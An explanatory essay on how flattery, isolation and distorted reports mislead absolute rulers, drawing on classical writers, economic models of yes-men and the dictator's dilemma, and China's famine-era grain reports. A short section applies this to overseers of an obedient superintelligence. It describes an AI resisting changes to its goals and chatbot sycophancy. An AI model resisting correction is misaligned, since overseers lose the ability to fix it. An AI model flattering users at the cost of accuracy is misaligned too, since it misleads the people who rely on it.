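# Flattery, isolation and false information around rulers with absolute power, and around the overseers of an obedient superintelligence

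## How power distorts what a ruler hears

Rulers learn most of what they know about their countries from other people, who usually owe their positions to the ruler. A minister may be promoted for bringing welcome news and dismissed or killed for bringing unwelcome news, so he has more to gain from pleasing the ruler than from informing him. This is called the courtier problem, and it also arises in companies, armies and party offices. The more power a ruler has over the people around him, the more reason they have to hide or distort the truth, and the less he may know.

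Some AI researchers want to build a very powerful system that obeys one person or a small group. Whoever controlled it could hold more power than any king has held, and might have less need of anyone able to tell them they were wrong. The way power distorted what past rulers heard is much better documented, and one Chinese, two Greek and one Italian writer each described a different part of it.

### Four early accounts

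Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BC, described the problem from the adviser's position. In a chapter of the *Han Feizi* on the difficulties of persuasion, he wrote that an adviser's main difficulty is usually knowing the ruler's mind and fitting his words to it, rather than having the knowledge or courage to speak. A misjudgement can be fatal. An adviser may unknowingly touch on a plan the ruler is hiding, or his good scheme may leak through somebody else and the ruler will suspect him. An adviser who has not yet won favour does badly even when he is right. If the ruler takes the advice and succeeds, he forgets to reward it, and if he ignores the advice and fails, he grows suspicious of the man who gave it. Such an adviser has little to gain and much to lose by giving true advice, though Han Fei did not put it in those terms.

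Han Fei tells stories in which correct advice is punished or distrusted, and in which a ruler's feelings change how he judges the same act. Duke Wu of Zheng, who secretly meant to attack the state of Hu, asked his ministers which state would make a good target. Guan Qisi correctly answered Hu, and the duke put him to death for it. The ruler of Hu took this as proof of friendship, dropped his guard and lost his state. In another story, rain brings down a rich man's wall, and both his son and an old neighbour warn that thieves will get in. When thieves do, the family admires the son's good sense but suspects the neighbour. In a third, Mi Zixia, the favourite of the ruler of Wei, took the royal carriage without leave to visit his sick mother, and another time gave the ruler the rest of a peach he had bitten into. The ruler praised both acts as devotion, but cited them as offences once his passion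 had cooled.

Han Fei recommends that an adviser start with flattery. The adviser should play up whatever the ruler is proud of, keep quiet about his past errors, and oppose him in argument only after long years of trust. Flattery gets the adviser a hearing, but in the meantime the ruler goes without hearing about his mistakes, which are among the things he most needs to know. In the next chapter, a man named He offers two kings in turn a genuine piece of jade. Their jeweller takes it for a stone, and each king cuts off one of He's feet. Han Fei concludes that a man who understands government and wants to avoid punishment can only keep his uncut jewels to himself. His own career went much the same way. An editors' note to Han Fei Tzu, as older translations spell the name, records that he went to the state of Qin as an envoy in 234 BC, that the king welcomed him at first and later jailed him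 at a minister's urging, and that he killed himself in prison.

These are anecdotes, some of them already centuries old when he told them. They show how honest advice could go wrong, but not how often it did. He also told one about a ruler who heard the truth and rejected it. While the army of Qin was besieging the city of Yiyang, the minister Gongzhong Peng told his ruler flatly that a neighbouring state's promise of help was empty. The ruler chose to believe the promise and lost the city.

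More than a century before Han Fei, the Athenian soldier and writer Xenophon described a court from the ruler's point of view in *Hiero*. In this fictional dialogue, the poet Simonides asks Hiero, a tyrant of Syracuse who was once a private citizen, which of the two enjoys life more. Simonides supposes that a tyrant enjoys what he hears, since everyone praises him and nobody abuses him to his face. Hiero replies that he takes no pleasure in this when he knows that "all harbour evil thoughts against the despot, in spite of their silence", and none in praise that sounds like flattery. Later he says the same of honours. People rise from their seats for a tyrant, make way for him in the street and bring him presents, but they do so out of fear, and they give most lavishly to those they hate when they are most afraid. People who loved him would do the same things, so he cannot tell from their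 behaviour whether they love or fear him. Hiero thinks it may even mislead him, because the people who plot against tyrants are most often the ones who make the greatest show of loving them.

Two more of the troubles that Xenophon's tyrant Hiero complains of affect what he can know. He is isolated, since he cannot safely attend the great festivals, has slaves where he used to have friends, and dreads both crowds and solitude. He also fears good men. The brave might strike for freedom, the wise might plot against him, and the just might attract a following, so he does away with them and relies on people he himself thinks worse. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off: a ruler must choose between able subordinates, who may betray him, and loyal ones, who may be poor judges.

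Simonides finds this too gloomy. He says a ruler can win affection by handing out the prizes himself and leaving the punishing to others. That might well make a ruler more popular, but it would not help him find out whether he was, and it would give everyone around him another reason to please him.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe's *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) treats Hiero's complaint as a problem of political economy. Repression makes people hide their views, so the ruler cannot tell how much support he has. He cannot use force or money to find out whether his subjects worship him sincerely or because he commands it. Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Greek cities sent him every prize for it, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened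 to music. Unlike Hiero, he believed the applause, but neither ruler knew what his audience thought. Another economist, Timur Kuran, uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not privately hold, under social or political pressure. Delegates who found the singing tedious but clapped anyway were falsifying their preferences, which kept Nero from learning what they thought.

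About AD 100 the Greek essayist Plutarch wrote a treatise on telling a flatterer from a friend, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (translated by Frank Cole Babbitt in 1927). He addressed it to Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene and a patron of the arts in Athens. Plutarch worried less about the spongers at rich men's tables, whom anyone can spot, than about the sober, busy, serious man who passes for a friend but seeks out the powerful and leaves when they lose their power. He argued that everyone is his own first and greatest flatterer, because self-love makes him a poor judge of himself, so an outsider only has to confirm what his victim already hopes is true.

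Plutarch suggests that a patron test a companion by pretending to change his own mind. The patron might condemn a man he praised yesterday, or announce that he is leaving public life, and see whether the companion changes with him. He might also make absurd suggestions and see whether the companion applauds them. These tests would catch the yes-man, an adviser who reports what he thinks his superior already believes. They would miss another type Plutarch describes, the flatterer who imitates frankness. This man scolds his patron about a badly placed piece of furniture or an overdue haircut but is silent when the patron neglects his children or squanders his money. A ruler with such flatterers can hear disagreement every day, but none about anything important. One of the Ptolemies, the Greek kings of Egypt, liked to pose as a scholar. His courtiers would argue with him about an obscure word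 until midnight, but none of them opposed his cruelty.

Plutarch thought flattery did its worst harm by giving vices the names of virtues. In Sicily, flatterers called the savagery of the tyrant Dionysius a hatred of wickedness. A ruler who accepts such descriptions could know every fact about his reign and still misjudge it, because the flatterers have changed the standard he judges by.

A ruler with absolute power lacks corrective feedback, meaning information or resistance from others that leads a decision-maker to notice and fix a mistake. Plutarch reports a remark by the philosopher Carneades that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse doesn't know who is a prince and throws any bad rider.

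In *The Prince*, written in the early sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli asked how a ruler might hear the truth without losing his authority. He argued that a prince can protect himself from flatterers only by showing people that the truth does not offend him, but that he loses respect if everyone may tell it to him. Machiavelli therefore advised the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on subjects he raises. The prince should ask about everything, listen patiently, decide alone and stick to the decision. He should favour counsellors more the more frankly they speak, and show his anger when he learns that someone has held back the truth. Machiavelli's counter-example is the emperor Maximilian I, who told nobody his plans. The men around him discovered them only when he began to carry them out, then objected and talked him round, so that he undid one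 day what he had done the day before.

Machiavelli's scheme is clever because it rewards candour with the prince's favour, which ordinarily rewards flattery. But a counsellor who may speak only when asked cannot warn the prince about something the prince has never thought to ask about. The prince must also recognise candour before he can reward it, which is hard if Plutarch is right that flatterers can fake frankness. Machiavelli partly concedes this when he writes that a prince who is not wise himself will hardly ever be well advised, because he cannot reconcile his counsellors' opinions or see through their interests. The scheme therefore works best for princes who are already wise, and they need it least.

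### Flattery, isolation and distortion

All four writers do not distinguish between flattery, isolation and information distortion, though each can occur without the others. Flattery is praise or agreement meant to please. Isolation is a ruler's loss of contact with people who know the facts and are free to state them. Information distortion is any difference between the truth and what reaches the ruler, whether caused by lying, omission, softening or selection.

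A ruler can be flattered, isolated or misinformed without the other two. Suppose a duke wants to march his army over an old bridge, and an engineer has measured it and knows that it will collapse. If the engineer praises the duke's generalship for ten minutes and then tells him that the bridge will not hold, he has flattered the duke but also given him the fact he needs. Now suppose the duke has shut himself up in a hunting lodge where he sees only a clerk, who knows nothing about bridges and would not dare to discuss them. If the clerk copies out the engineer's finding word for word, the duke is correctly informed and nobody has flattered him, but he is isolated. He cannot question the engineer, and he could not notice if the clerk made a mistake. Finally, suppose the engineer dines with the duke every week, tells him to his face that he is a mediocre general and, because his own cousin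 built the bridge, assures him that it is sound. The duke then has false information, though he is neither flattered nor isolated.

Flattery, isolation and distortion need different remedies. A ban on praise would do nothing about the cousin, and more guests at dinner would help only if one of them had also measured the bridge. The three tend to reinforce one another, since a ruler who rewards flattery drives off blunt people and then has trouble catching false reports. But an archive full of grovelling letters does not by itself show that the ruler was misinformed.

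### Rulers who might not need courtiers

The courtier problem depends on the ruler needing other people to find things out and get things done. That may not be true of whoever controls a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

Some researchers want to make such a system corrigible, meaning that it would let its overseers correct it, change it or shut it down, and would work to preserve their ability to correct it. The overseers are the person or small group it obeys, called its "principal" in part of the literature. Human values are complicated, and training might give an AI only a rough copy of them. Such an AI would have reason to resist changes to its goals, because they would interfere with achieving the goals it already had, and its makers might not get a second chance. Advocates argue that corrigibility is a simpler target than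 human values, and that a mostly corrigible system will let its makers fix the remaining flaws. The drawback is that the AI leaves questions of right and wrong largely to its overseers. If they told it to make a terrible weapon, it would check repeatedly that they understood the consequences, and then make it.

Nobody has shown that such a system is possible. If someone does build one, the old texts suggest two questions about its overseers.

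Other people might no longer correct the overseers of an obedient superintelligence. Ordinary rulers depend on their subjects' work, so they get some corrective feedback even from subjects who never speak frankly. Soldiers desert, officials delay, and cities fall. Overseers whose AI did the work could ignore all of these people, who would know they could be ignored.

Another question is whether the AI would increase or reduce the overseers' isolation. It would have no job to lose and no relatives who could profit from its reports, and it could find out more than any ministry. But it would also obey the overseers, perhaps even if they told it to avoid certain subjects. Today's chatbots already show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

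### The cases and what each can test

No one has yet observed people overseeing a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from similar situations. The most useful cases show what subordinates knew, what they reported, and what the person at the top then did. Without all three, it is hard to tell distortion from honest error, or from stubbornness like that of the ruler who lost Yiyang.

China's false grain reports of 1958–1961 show what happens to figures when frightened officials pass them up a long chain of command. Stalin, by contrast, had many warnings before the German attack of 1941, so his case can show whether fear and suspicion shape what a ruler believes as well as what he hears. Saddam Hussein and Vladimir Putin each went to war on bad advice, decades apart and in very different states, which helps to show whether the problem lies in a particular regime or in one-man rule.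 The Chinese government's efforts since Mao to get honest reports show how well remedies work. Chief executives can dismiss people but not kill them, so their cases show whether flattery depends on terror. Experiments that give power to ordinary volunteers help to separate the effects of power from the character of people who seek it. Chatbots show whether an adviser with no career to protect can still flatter.

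The historical cases are skewed towards disasters, because a ruler who heard an unwelcome truth and called off a war leaves historians little to study. The famous failures can therefore show how information gets distorted, but not how often this happens. The experiments and the Chinese reforms only partly correct for this bias.

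## Models of why subordinates hide the truth

The old writers blamed flattery on fear, ambition and vanity. Since the 1990s economists and political scientists have also studied it with formal models, in which each person knows what he wants, works out what the others will do and chooses whatever serves him best. With such a model they can show whether an incentive alone would make a sensible person hide the truth, and what a ruler who understood the incentive could do about it, though they cannot prove why a particular courtier lied.

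### Paying people to agree

*A Theory of "Yes Men"*, by the economist Canice Prendergast (1993), shows how honest reporting can break down in an ordinary firm, without a tyrant. In the model, a firm wants a worker to find something out, such as how many people will buy a new lamp. Nobody can observe his effort, so the firm ties his pay to the quality of his answer. There are no sales figures yet to check the answer against, so his supervisor has to judge it by her own opinion. The worker therefore does best when his answer resembles hers. If his research points to 1,000 buyers and he suspects that she expects 5,000, he will report a number in between.

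In this model, the incentives a firm uses to make people work also push them to agree with their supervisor, even if she isn't vain. Stronger incentives bring both more effort and more slanted reports. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Conformity wastes information even when workers do not mind risk, and it tends to move decisions up to the boss, who then relies still more on her own opinion.

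Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a better contract removes the conflict. Under their "integrity contract," the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. This may work for firms, because a worker can sue a firm that breaks its contract, but a minister can't enforce a king's promise to reward bad news.

The economist Walter Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that a firm run on flattery loses money and tends to go bankrupt. He thought the real yes-man problem lay in governments, which have no such automatic check. Bankruptcy is a crude correction, though, because it removes a badly informed boss without giving him better information.

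Prendergast's worker risks only part of his pay. He has no rivals at court and faces no threat of execution, so the model probably understates a minister's temptation to agree. Advisers can also slant their advice when nobody pays them by results. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who wants almost the same thing as the person he advises, except that he ignores what she could gain by turning down every project. Suppose a town engineer thinks a new drain would do more good than a new bridge, but expects the council to find the drain unconvincing and build nothing. He may recommend the bridge to get the council to act, even though he and the council would both be better off with the drain. He may do this even if he fears nobody and has no career at stake. It happens when doing nothing is moderately attractive to the council.

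### What a yes is worth

How much does a ruler lose by having a yes-man? Suppose a king consults one adviser about 400 plans, half of which will fail. The adviser privately judges 80% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones correctly. He tells the king his judgement 25% of the time, and the rest of the time he says yes whatever he thinks.

The adviser privately recognises 160 of the 200 bad plans as bad and objects to a quarter of those, or 40. He wrongly doubts 40 of the 200 good plans and objects to 10 of them. He says yes to all the others.

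| | Plan fails | Plan succeeds | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser says yes | 160 | 190 | 46% |
| Adviser says no | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The king knows that a plan has a 50% chance of failing before he consults anyone. If his adviser approves the plan, the true risk is about 46%, so the king has learned almost nothing. But if he believes the adviser is being honest, he will put the risk at 20%, which is how often an honest adviser would be wrong.

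Suppose the king approves a plan whenever he thinks its risk of failure is below a third. If he trusts his adviser, he approves all 350 plans the adviser endorsed, and 160 of them fail. If he knows exactly how often the adviser flatters him, he rejects all 350, including the 190 that would have succeeded. He is no longer deceived, but he still can't tell which endorsements were sincere.

A no from this yes-man is as informative as a no from an honest man, because he says no only when he means it, though he may say yes just to please. This holds however rarely he is candid. If he gave his real opinion only 5% of the time, the risk would be 49% after a yes and still 80% after a no. But the king would hear a no only ten times in 400 plans, and two of those ten would be mistaken. If the king punishes advisers whose objections turn out wrong, he may soon hear none.

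Dissent loses this value if people have something to gain from it. Plutarch's flatterer who imitates frankness would sometimes object for show, and a courtier who knows the king wants an excuse to drop a plan will object to it. The example also assumes that the adviser is candid at random. Real advisers are probably franker about small matters, so their useful objections would mostly concern the least important plans.

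Asking more people would help the king if they judged the plan separately. If ten such advisers did so and all said yes, the risk of failure would fall to about 15%, because at least one would have objected to a bad plan nearly nine times in ten. But courtiers listen to one another. If nine of them repeat whatever the first one says, ten yeses give the king no more information than one, and the risk is still 46%.

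Small exaggerations compound in a long chain of command. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain, and five layers of officials each add 10% before passing the figure up. The reported harvest rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161 tonnes. Each official could excuse his addition as optimism, but a government that takes 30% of the reported harvest will take 48% of the real one. Chinese officials passed inflated grain figures up a chain like this in 1958.

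A ruler who knows about the padding might divide every figure by 1.61, but that works only if every district pads by the same proportion. An honest district that reports 100 tonnes will appear to have grown only 62. Its officials can end up punished for telling the truth, and they will learn to exaggerate like the rest.

### Whether ignorance makes a ruler less secure

A ruler also wants to know whether his subjects support him, and Wintrobe argued that repression hides this from him. In Wintrobe's model, a dictator divides his resources between repression and benefits that win support, while his subjects decide what to say about him. Wintrobe concluded that such a dictator has more to fear the more powerful he becomes.

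There is good evidence that people do hide their views in this way. *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, examined the jump in Vladimir Putin's popularity after Russia annexed Crimea. The study used a national survey that questioned the same people before and after the jump, and a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody has to admit to agreeing with any particular one. Among the Russians who began supporting Putin after the annexation, three quarters were at least partly pretending. Since outside researchers could measure this pretence, a ruler who wanted to could presumably measure it too.

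Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, accept that repression hides discontent but argue that this need not make a ruler less secure, because the police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt.

Their model has two players, a ruler and an opposition, and neither knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see the same public sign, such as a cheering crowd or an opinion poll. A popular ruler always sees support. An unpopular one may see it too, because frightened people pretend to support him, and this is more likely under a more repressive regime. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces in advance, which costs less in a more repressive state. The opposition then decides whether to challenge him, which also has a cost. The ruler falls only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised, and faces a challenge.

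If the public sign is hostile, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises and survives. A cheering crowd is harder to interpret. Let p be the chance, before anyone sees the sign, that the ruler is popular, and q the chance that an unpopular ruler sees support anyway. After the crowd cheers, the chance that he is popular is p / (p + (1 − p) × q). As repression raises q, this chance falls towards p, so he learns less from the cheering.

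In an illustrative example, with numbers that are not from the paper, p is 40% and the opposition will rise if it thinks the ruler is more than 40% likely to be unpopular. Holding power is worth 100 to the ruler.

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler sees support | Chance that a ruler who sees support is popular | What power is worth after he pays to mobilise | What happens when he sees support |
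|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25% | 73% | 10 | He does nothing, the opposition stays at home, and he survives |
| Moderate | 75% | 47% | 40 | He gambles on the cheers, the opposition rises, and he survives 47% of the time |
| Severe | 95% | 41% | 80 | He mobilises, the opposition stays at home, and he survives |

Under mild repression there is no dilemma, because the ruler and the opposition both have good reason to believe that public displays of support are sincere. Under severe repression neither side believes them, but mobilising is so easy that the ruler does it every time, often against a threat that does not exist. He can lose power only under intermediate repression, where he hopes that the support is real and the opposition bets that it isn't. This intermediate range exists only for rulers who were fairly unlikely to be popular in the first place.

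In the 2024 working paper, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues give Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania as an example. In 1968 tens of thousands of people in a Bucharest square cheered as he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. When he spoke in the same square in December 1989, the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. He fits the middle band in one respect, since he misjudged his support and was not ready for a revolt. But a ruler in the model knows the odds and takes a calculated risk, whereas Ceaușescu looked astonished by the jeering.

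Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds only over part of the range of repression. With the numbers above, a ruler who uses no repression can expect a value of 40. If he is popular, he keeps power without mobilising, but if he is not, he has to mobilise without a standing force, which uses up all that power is worth to him. As repression rises, more people pretend to support him, and at first this helps him avoid mobilising because the opposition is fooled too. His expected value reaches a first peak just before the opposition stops believing the crowd, when an unpopular ruler has a 44% chance of seeing support. If mobilising would leave him 20 at that point, he can expect about 73. With slightly more repression, the opposition starts to rise against him and his expected value drops to about 47. It climbs again as mobilising gets easier, and under severe repression he can expect 80.

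In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler in the middle band can also hold an election that is partly rigged but that he might lose. He should arrange to win whenever he is popular, and only some of the time when he is not (59% of the time in the example). After a victory, the chance that he is unpopular drops from 53% to 40%, just low enough for the opposition to stay at home. Holding the election raises his chance of survival from 47% to 78%. If he rigged the vote more heavily, a victory would convince nobody. The more repressive the regime, the more honest the election has to be, because cheering crowds are weaker evidence that he is popular. In the severe case an election would give him only a 69% chance of survival, so he prefers to mobilise.

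Rulers who hold such elections risk losing power, as Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile did after losing votes they had allowed. The scheme also requires the ruler to set the terms beforehand, such as which candidates may stand or where observers may go, and then keep to them. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in a survey of research on dictatorships, *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024), warn that models of this type can overstate a dictator's power to bind himself. Ceaușescu's Romania held elections, but every candidate belonged to the official front, so nobody could learn anything from the result.

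If a ruler can also choose in advance how repressive to be, elections may lead him to choose more repression or less. Without elections, a ruler who cannot build a very strong police state would normally keep repression just below the level at which his enemies stop believing the crowds. With elections, he can safely go beyond that level. A ruler who could build a very strong police state might do so without elections, but may settle for something milder if he holds them.

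An earlier version, Gehlbach and Luo's *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2022), made the stronger claim that the dilemma vanishes if the ruler can adjust punishments to produce any amount of self-censorship. The later result is narrower and easier to believe, but it depends on a single quantity, repressiveness, which governs both how much people pretend and how easily the ruler can mobilise. A real state could have many riot police and few informers, or the reverse. Nobody has measured where any actual country lies on the scale. An online re-derivation of the published article, *[Replication] Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, which appears to be machine-written, makes both criticisms but finds no error in the mathematics. It also reports that an appendix to the article gives the ruler some private intelligence.

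The model assumes that repression hides what people think, and covers only whether this harms the ruler. Apart from the mild ruler, the safest ruler is also the worst informed, because he mobilises every year and never finds out whether he needed to. The election doesn't tell him much either, since it works by persuading his opponents, and an unpopular ruler learns the truth from it only when he loses. The model also deals only with what the ruler knows about his popularity, and a ruler who has made himself safe from revolt may still need to know other facts, such as how much grain there is.

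### Choosing servants

In all these models the ruler's subordinates are fixed, but rulers can also choose them. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin asked why dictators so often choose badly. According to Gehlbach, theirs was the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

In one model, a dictator chooses how able a vizier to appoint, and an enemy then seeks the vizier's help in overthrowing the dictator. An able vizier can tell a strong enemy from a weak one, so he can betray the dictator when the plot is likely to succeed. Suppose that half of all plots are strong and succeed 90% of the time, the rest are weak and succeed 10% of the time, and no vizier will join a plot with less than a 60% chance of success. A vizier who cannot tell the plots apart gives each one a 50% chance and stays loyal, while an able vizier joins every strong plot.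 Dictators therefore have reason to appoint mediocre viziers, and weak dictators have the most reason.

Rewards and punishments are of limited help, because a traitor need fear punishment only if the dictator survives to inflict it, and a loyal subordinate gets his reward only if the dictator keeps his promise.

In this model the ruler is badly informed even though nobody lies to him. The ability to tell which threats are serious makes a vizier both useful and dangerous. A less able vizier knows little, though he may honestly report all of it.

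Sonin himself, in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), called this a toy model, like the simplified atoms of school physics, and thought it unsuited to precise forecasts. It reduces a whole government to a few people and leaves out the vizier's choice of what to report. Egorov and Sonin warn against mistaking a game between a dictator and a subordinate for a description of a dictatorship. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers another explanation for why dictators prefer less competent subordinates, based on what those subordinates could expect elsewhere. A capable official may do well under the next ruler too, so he has less reason to protect this one.

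Egorov and Sonin describe two ways a ruler could try to find things out without his viziers. He can allow a free press, as some dictators without oil money partly do, but his subjects may then learn from it how many others are discontented. Or he can rely on secret services, but then he has to share power and money with them. A police chief who controls what the ruler knows is in much the same position as the vizier.

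These choices can reinforce one another. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine? A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin argue that a dictator who fears betrayal surrounds himself with incompetent loyalists, makes poor decisions as a result, and uses more repression to make up for them. Repression also makes losing office more dangerous for him, because a rival who overthrows a ruler known for killing his opponents has more reason to kill him. Egorov and Sonin think that dictators almost always end up in an "informational vacuum". That is a strong claim, because the best-known dictators are the ones who failed, and they may not be typical.

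Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, suggested that a ruler can learn about his subordinates from their flattery. In their model, subordinates differ in how loyal and how unscrupulous they are. The ruler invites them to take part in a cult of personality, and they decide how far to go. Absurd praise is unpleasant to give insincerely, but it is easier for the loyal, who half believe it, and for the unscrupulous, who don't mind lying. The ruler watches who joins in and assigns jobs accordingly. He may want loyal people to supervise others and unscrupulous people to run the secret police.

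In one model, asking for absurd praise improves the ruler's appointments under a wide range of conditions, and most of all when he values the same traits that make flattery easy. But he must not believe the praise, and he must keep asking for more, because an absurd statement no longer distinguishes anyone once everyone has learned to say it.

In *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), on his blog Abandoned Footnotes, the political scientist Xavier Márquez doubted that real cults work this way. If the rewards are large enough, opportunists will flatter as hard as believers, and the ruler cannot tell them apart. Stalin did not need flattery to find out which colleagues were ruthless, since he had seen them crush peasant risings. Lin Biao did much to promote the cult of Mao but seems to have had no illusions about him, and Mao suspected his motives anyway. Márquez thought the cults of Stalin and Mao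 served more to stop rivals from combining against the leader. The demand for ever greater praise is easier to document. Márquez quotes the historian Malte Rolf, who found that Soviet towns and institutes named themselves after leaders until nearly all bore a leader's name and the honour no longer meant anything.

Even where the screening works, the ruler learns only which subordinates will say anything, and he should not believe their reports. If he fills his government with such people, his staff will be obedient, but he will not be able to rely on them for information. The model omits this drawback because its subordinates only flatter and do their jobs, and never have to tell him anything. It also assumes that he gets no pleasure from praise, so it would not apply to Nero.

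### People who believe their own reports

In each of these models, the people who hide the truth know what it is, but real officials may deceive themselves first. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou, models people who care now about how their future looks and can choose how to interpret and remember bad news. In his model, denial spreads when it harms others. If my colleagues ignore a danger, my prospects get worse, so the truth becomes more painful to me and I have more reason to ignore it too. When one person's denial benefits the others, they have less reason to deny the truth themselves, because it becomes easier to face.

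Bénabou concluded that both realism and delusion spread down a hierarchy from its leaders. Better contracts, protection for dissenters and a ruler who discounts all agreement can get an official to say what he privately knows. They would do little good with a deluded official, because he has persuaded himself not to notice the truth.

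## China's false grain reports, 1958–1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make China a rich industrial country within a few years. Officials merged the peasants' farms into people's communes of several thousand households each, replaced family kitchens with communal canteens, and put about ninety million people to work making steel, many of them in small home-made furnaces. They also reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain from the villages based on those reports, and the famine that followed killed more people than any other in history.

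Nobody knows exactly how many people died in the famine. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million (Ansley Coale, 1981), 30 million (Judith Banister, 1987) and 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010). The estimates differ partly because the death records are poor, and partly because researchers have to guess how many people would have died in normal years. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter used death counts that local party committees made soon after the famine. He thinks two to three million of the victims died by torture or summary execution.

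### How the harvest grew on its way up

In December 1958 the Party announced that China had harvested 375 million tonnes of grain that year, almost twice the 195 million of 1957. In August 1959 it cut the figure to 250 million. After Mao's death, government statisticians put it at about 200 million, so the first announcement was nearly 90% too high. Five layers of officials could produce an error of that size without an outrageous lie at any layer, if each raised the figure it received by a little over 13%.

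Some of the lies were still outrageous. Newspapers printed record yields, which people called "satellites" after the Soviet Sputnik, and local leaders tried to beat them. In September 1958 Huanjiang, a county in southern China, claimed more than 65 tonnes of rice from a plot of about a fifteenth of a hectare. Its officials had moved nearly ripe plants there from many other fields. One of the first communes, at Chayashan in Henan province, was named Sputnik. Officials from counties, communes and villages all over China went there and learned what a successful commune was supposed to look like. Mao later said that it had 3,000 visitors a day in the summer of 1958, most of them officials.

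A county secretary who reported true figures would have looked lazy compared with his neighbours, and perhaps disloyal. The Party had purged its critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, so he knew that disloyalty could be punished. The purge also sent many able officials away for "re-education" in 1958, including statisticians who could have checked the claims. Provincial secretaries, who received the counties' figures, competed with one another in the same way. In Beijing, a Standing Committee of about seven men made nearly all the decisions about grain, and Mao cut its meetings from two a week to six a year.

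Mao had also made clear what he hoped to hear. His *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959) describes how this worked for steel. He first talked to colleagues about making six million tonnes, and they thought it possible. In June 1958 he raised this to 10.7 million. He recalled that he read many reports on the furnaces and that "everyone said it could be done". Like the worker in Prendergast's model, his subordinates knew his opinion before they gave theirs. Even a casual remark could become policy. When a reporter in Shandong asked him whether the communes were good, he said they were, and the newspaper printed it. Mao concluded that reporters should keep away in future.

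Before 1958 local leaders had often under-reported harvests to please the peasants, to keep grain for themselves, or to stop Beijing from expecting too much next time. The government therefore had some reason to doubt reports of small harvests. When the huge crop reported for 1958 failed to turn up in the granaries, the shortfall should have exposed the false figures. Instead, officials concluded that the peasants had stolen and hidden the grain, and they ran campaigns, some of them violent, to find it.

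### How the false harvest emptied the villages

The government set a grain quota for each province at the start of the year. The province divided it among its prefectures, the prefectures among their counties, and so on down to the communes, which handed over the grain after the autumn harvest. In principle, the state took only the surplus that villagers did not need for food and seed. But it calculated that surplus from earlier harvests, and checking a harvest often took more than a year, so a quota could be based on figures two or more years old. The state used some of the grain to feed the cities, exported some to pay for industrial equipment, and stored the rest.

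Villagers could do little to protect themselves. Officials had banned private stores of grain, and the law tied peasants to their communes. Militiamen stopped, arrested and beat people who tried to flee to the cities, according to *Tombstone*, a London Review of Books essay on the journalist Yang Jisheng's history of the famine. The roadblocks also kept out villagers who could have told people in the cities what was happening.

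Meng and colleagues calculate that the rural population needed an average of 804 calories per person per day to avoid mass deaths, and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy children. These amounts equal about 82 and 190 kilograms of grain a year. Suppose a fertile village expects to harvest 400 kilograms per person and a poor one expects 220. The state plans to leave each village 190 kilograms per person and sets its quota at the rest. Both harvests then turn out 30% smaller than expected.

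| Kilograms of grain per person | Fertile village | Poor village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 220 |
| Quota | 210 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 280 | 154 |
| Left to eat | 70 | 124 |
| Quota if officials exaggerated the expected harvest by a fifth | 290 | 74 |
| Left to eat after the larger quota | Nothing, and 10 still owing | 80 |

With honest figures, people in the fertile village starve while those in the poor one barely survive, because the quota is a fixed amount rather than a share of the actual crop. With exaggerated figures, the fertile village owes more grain than it grew, and the poor village is left with slightly less than it needs to survive.

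The state's share of the crop rose by about a quarter in 1958 and by more than a quarter again in 1959, although output per person dropped by about 15% that year. In the 1959–60 purchasing season, officials collected almost 40% of the crop, and the state kept 28% of the crop after selling some back to the villages.

### Careers and quotas

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) tested whether ambition made provincial leaders take too much grain. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) explains the career ladder behind that argument. The Party's top ranks were the Politburo, with about twenty members, then the full members of the Central Committee, then its alternate members. Most Politburo members had founded the Party, made the Long March or fought as guerrillas before 1949, and it was very hard for anyone else to get in. Full members without such a past therefore had little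 hope of promotion. Alternates could still become full members, with much more status and privilege, so they had more reason to impress Mao.

Kung and Chen found that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher than provinces under full members. This difference was associated with about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

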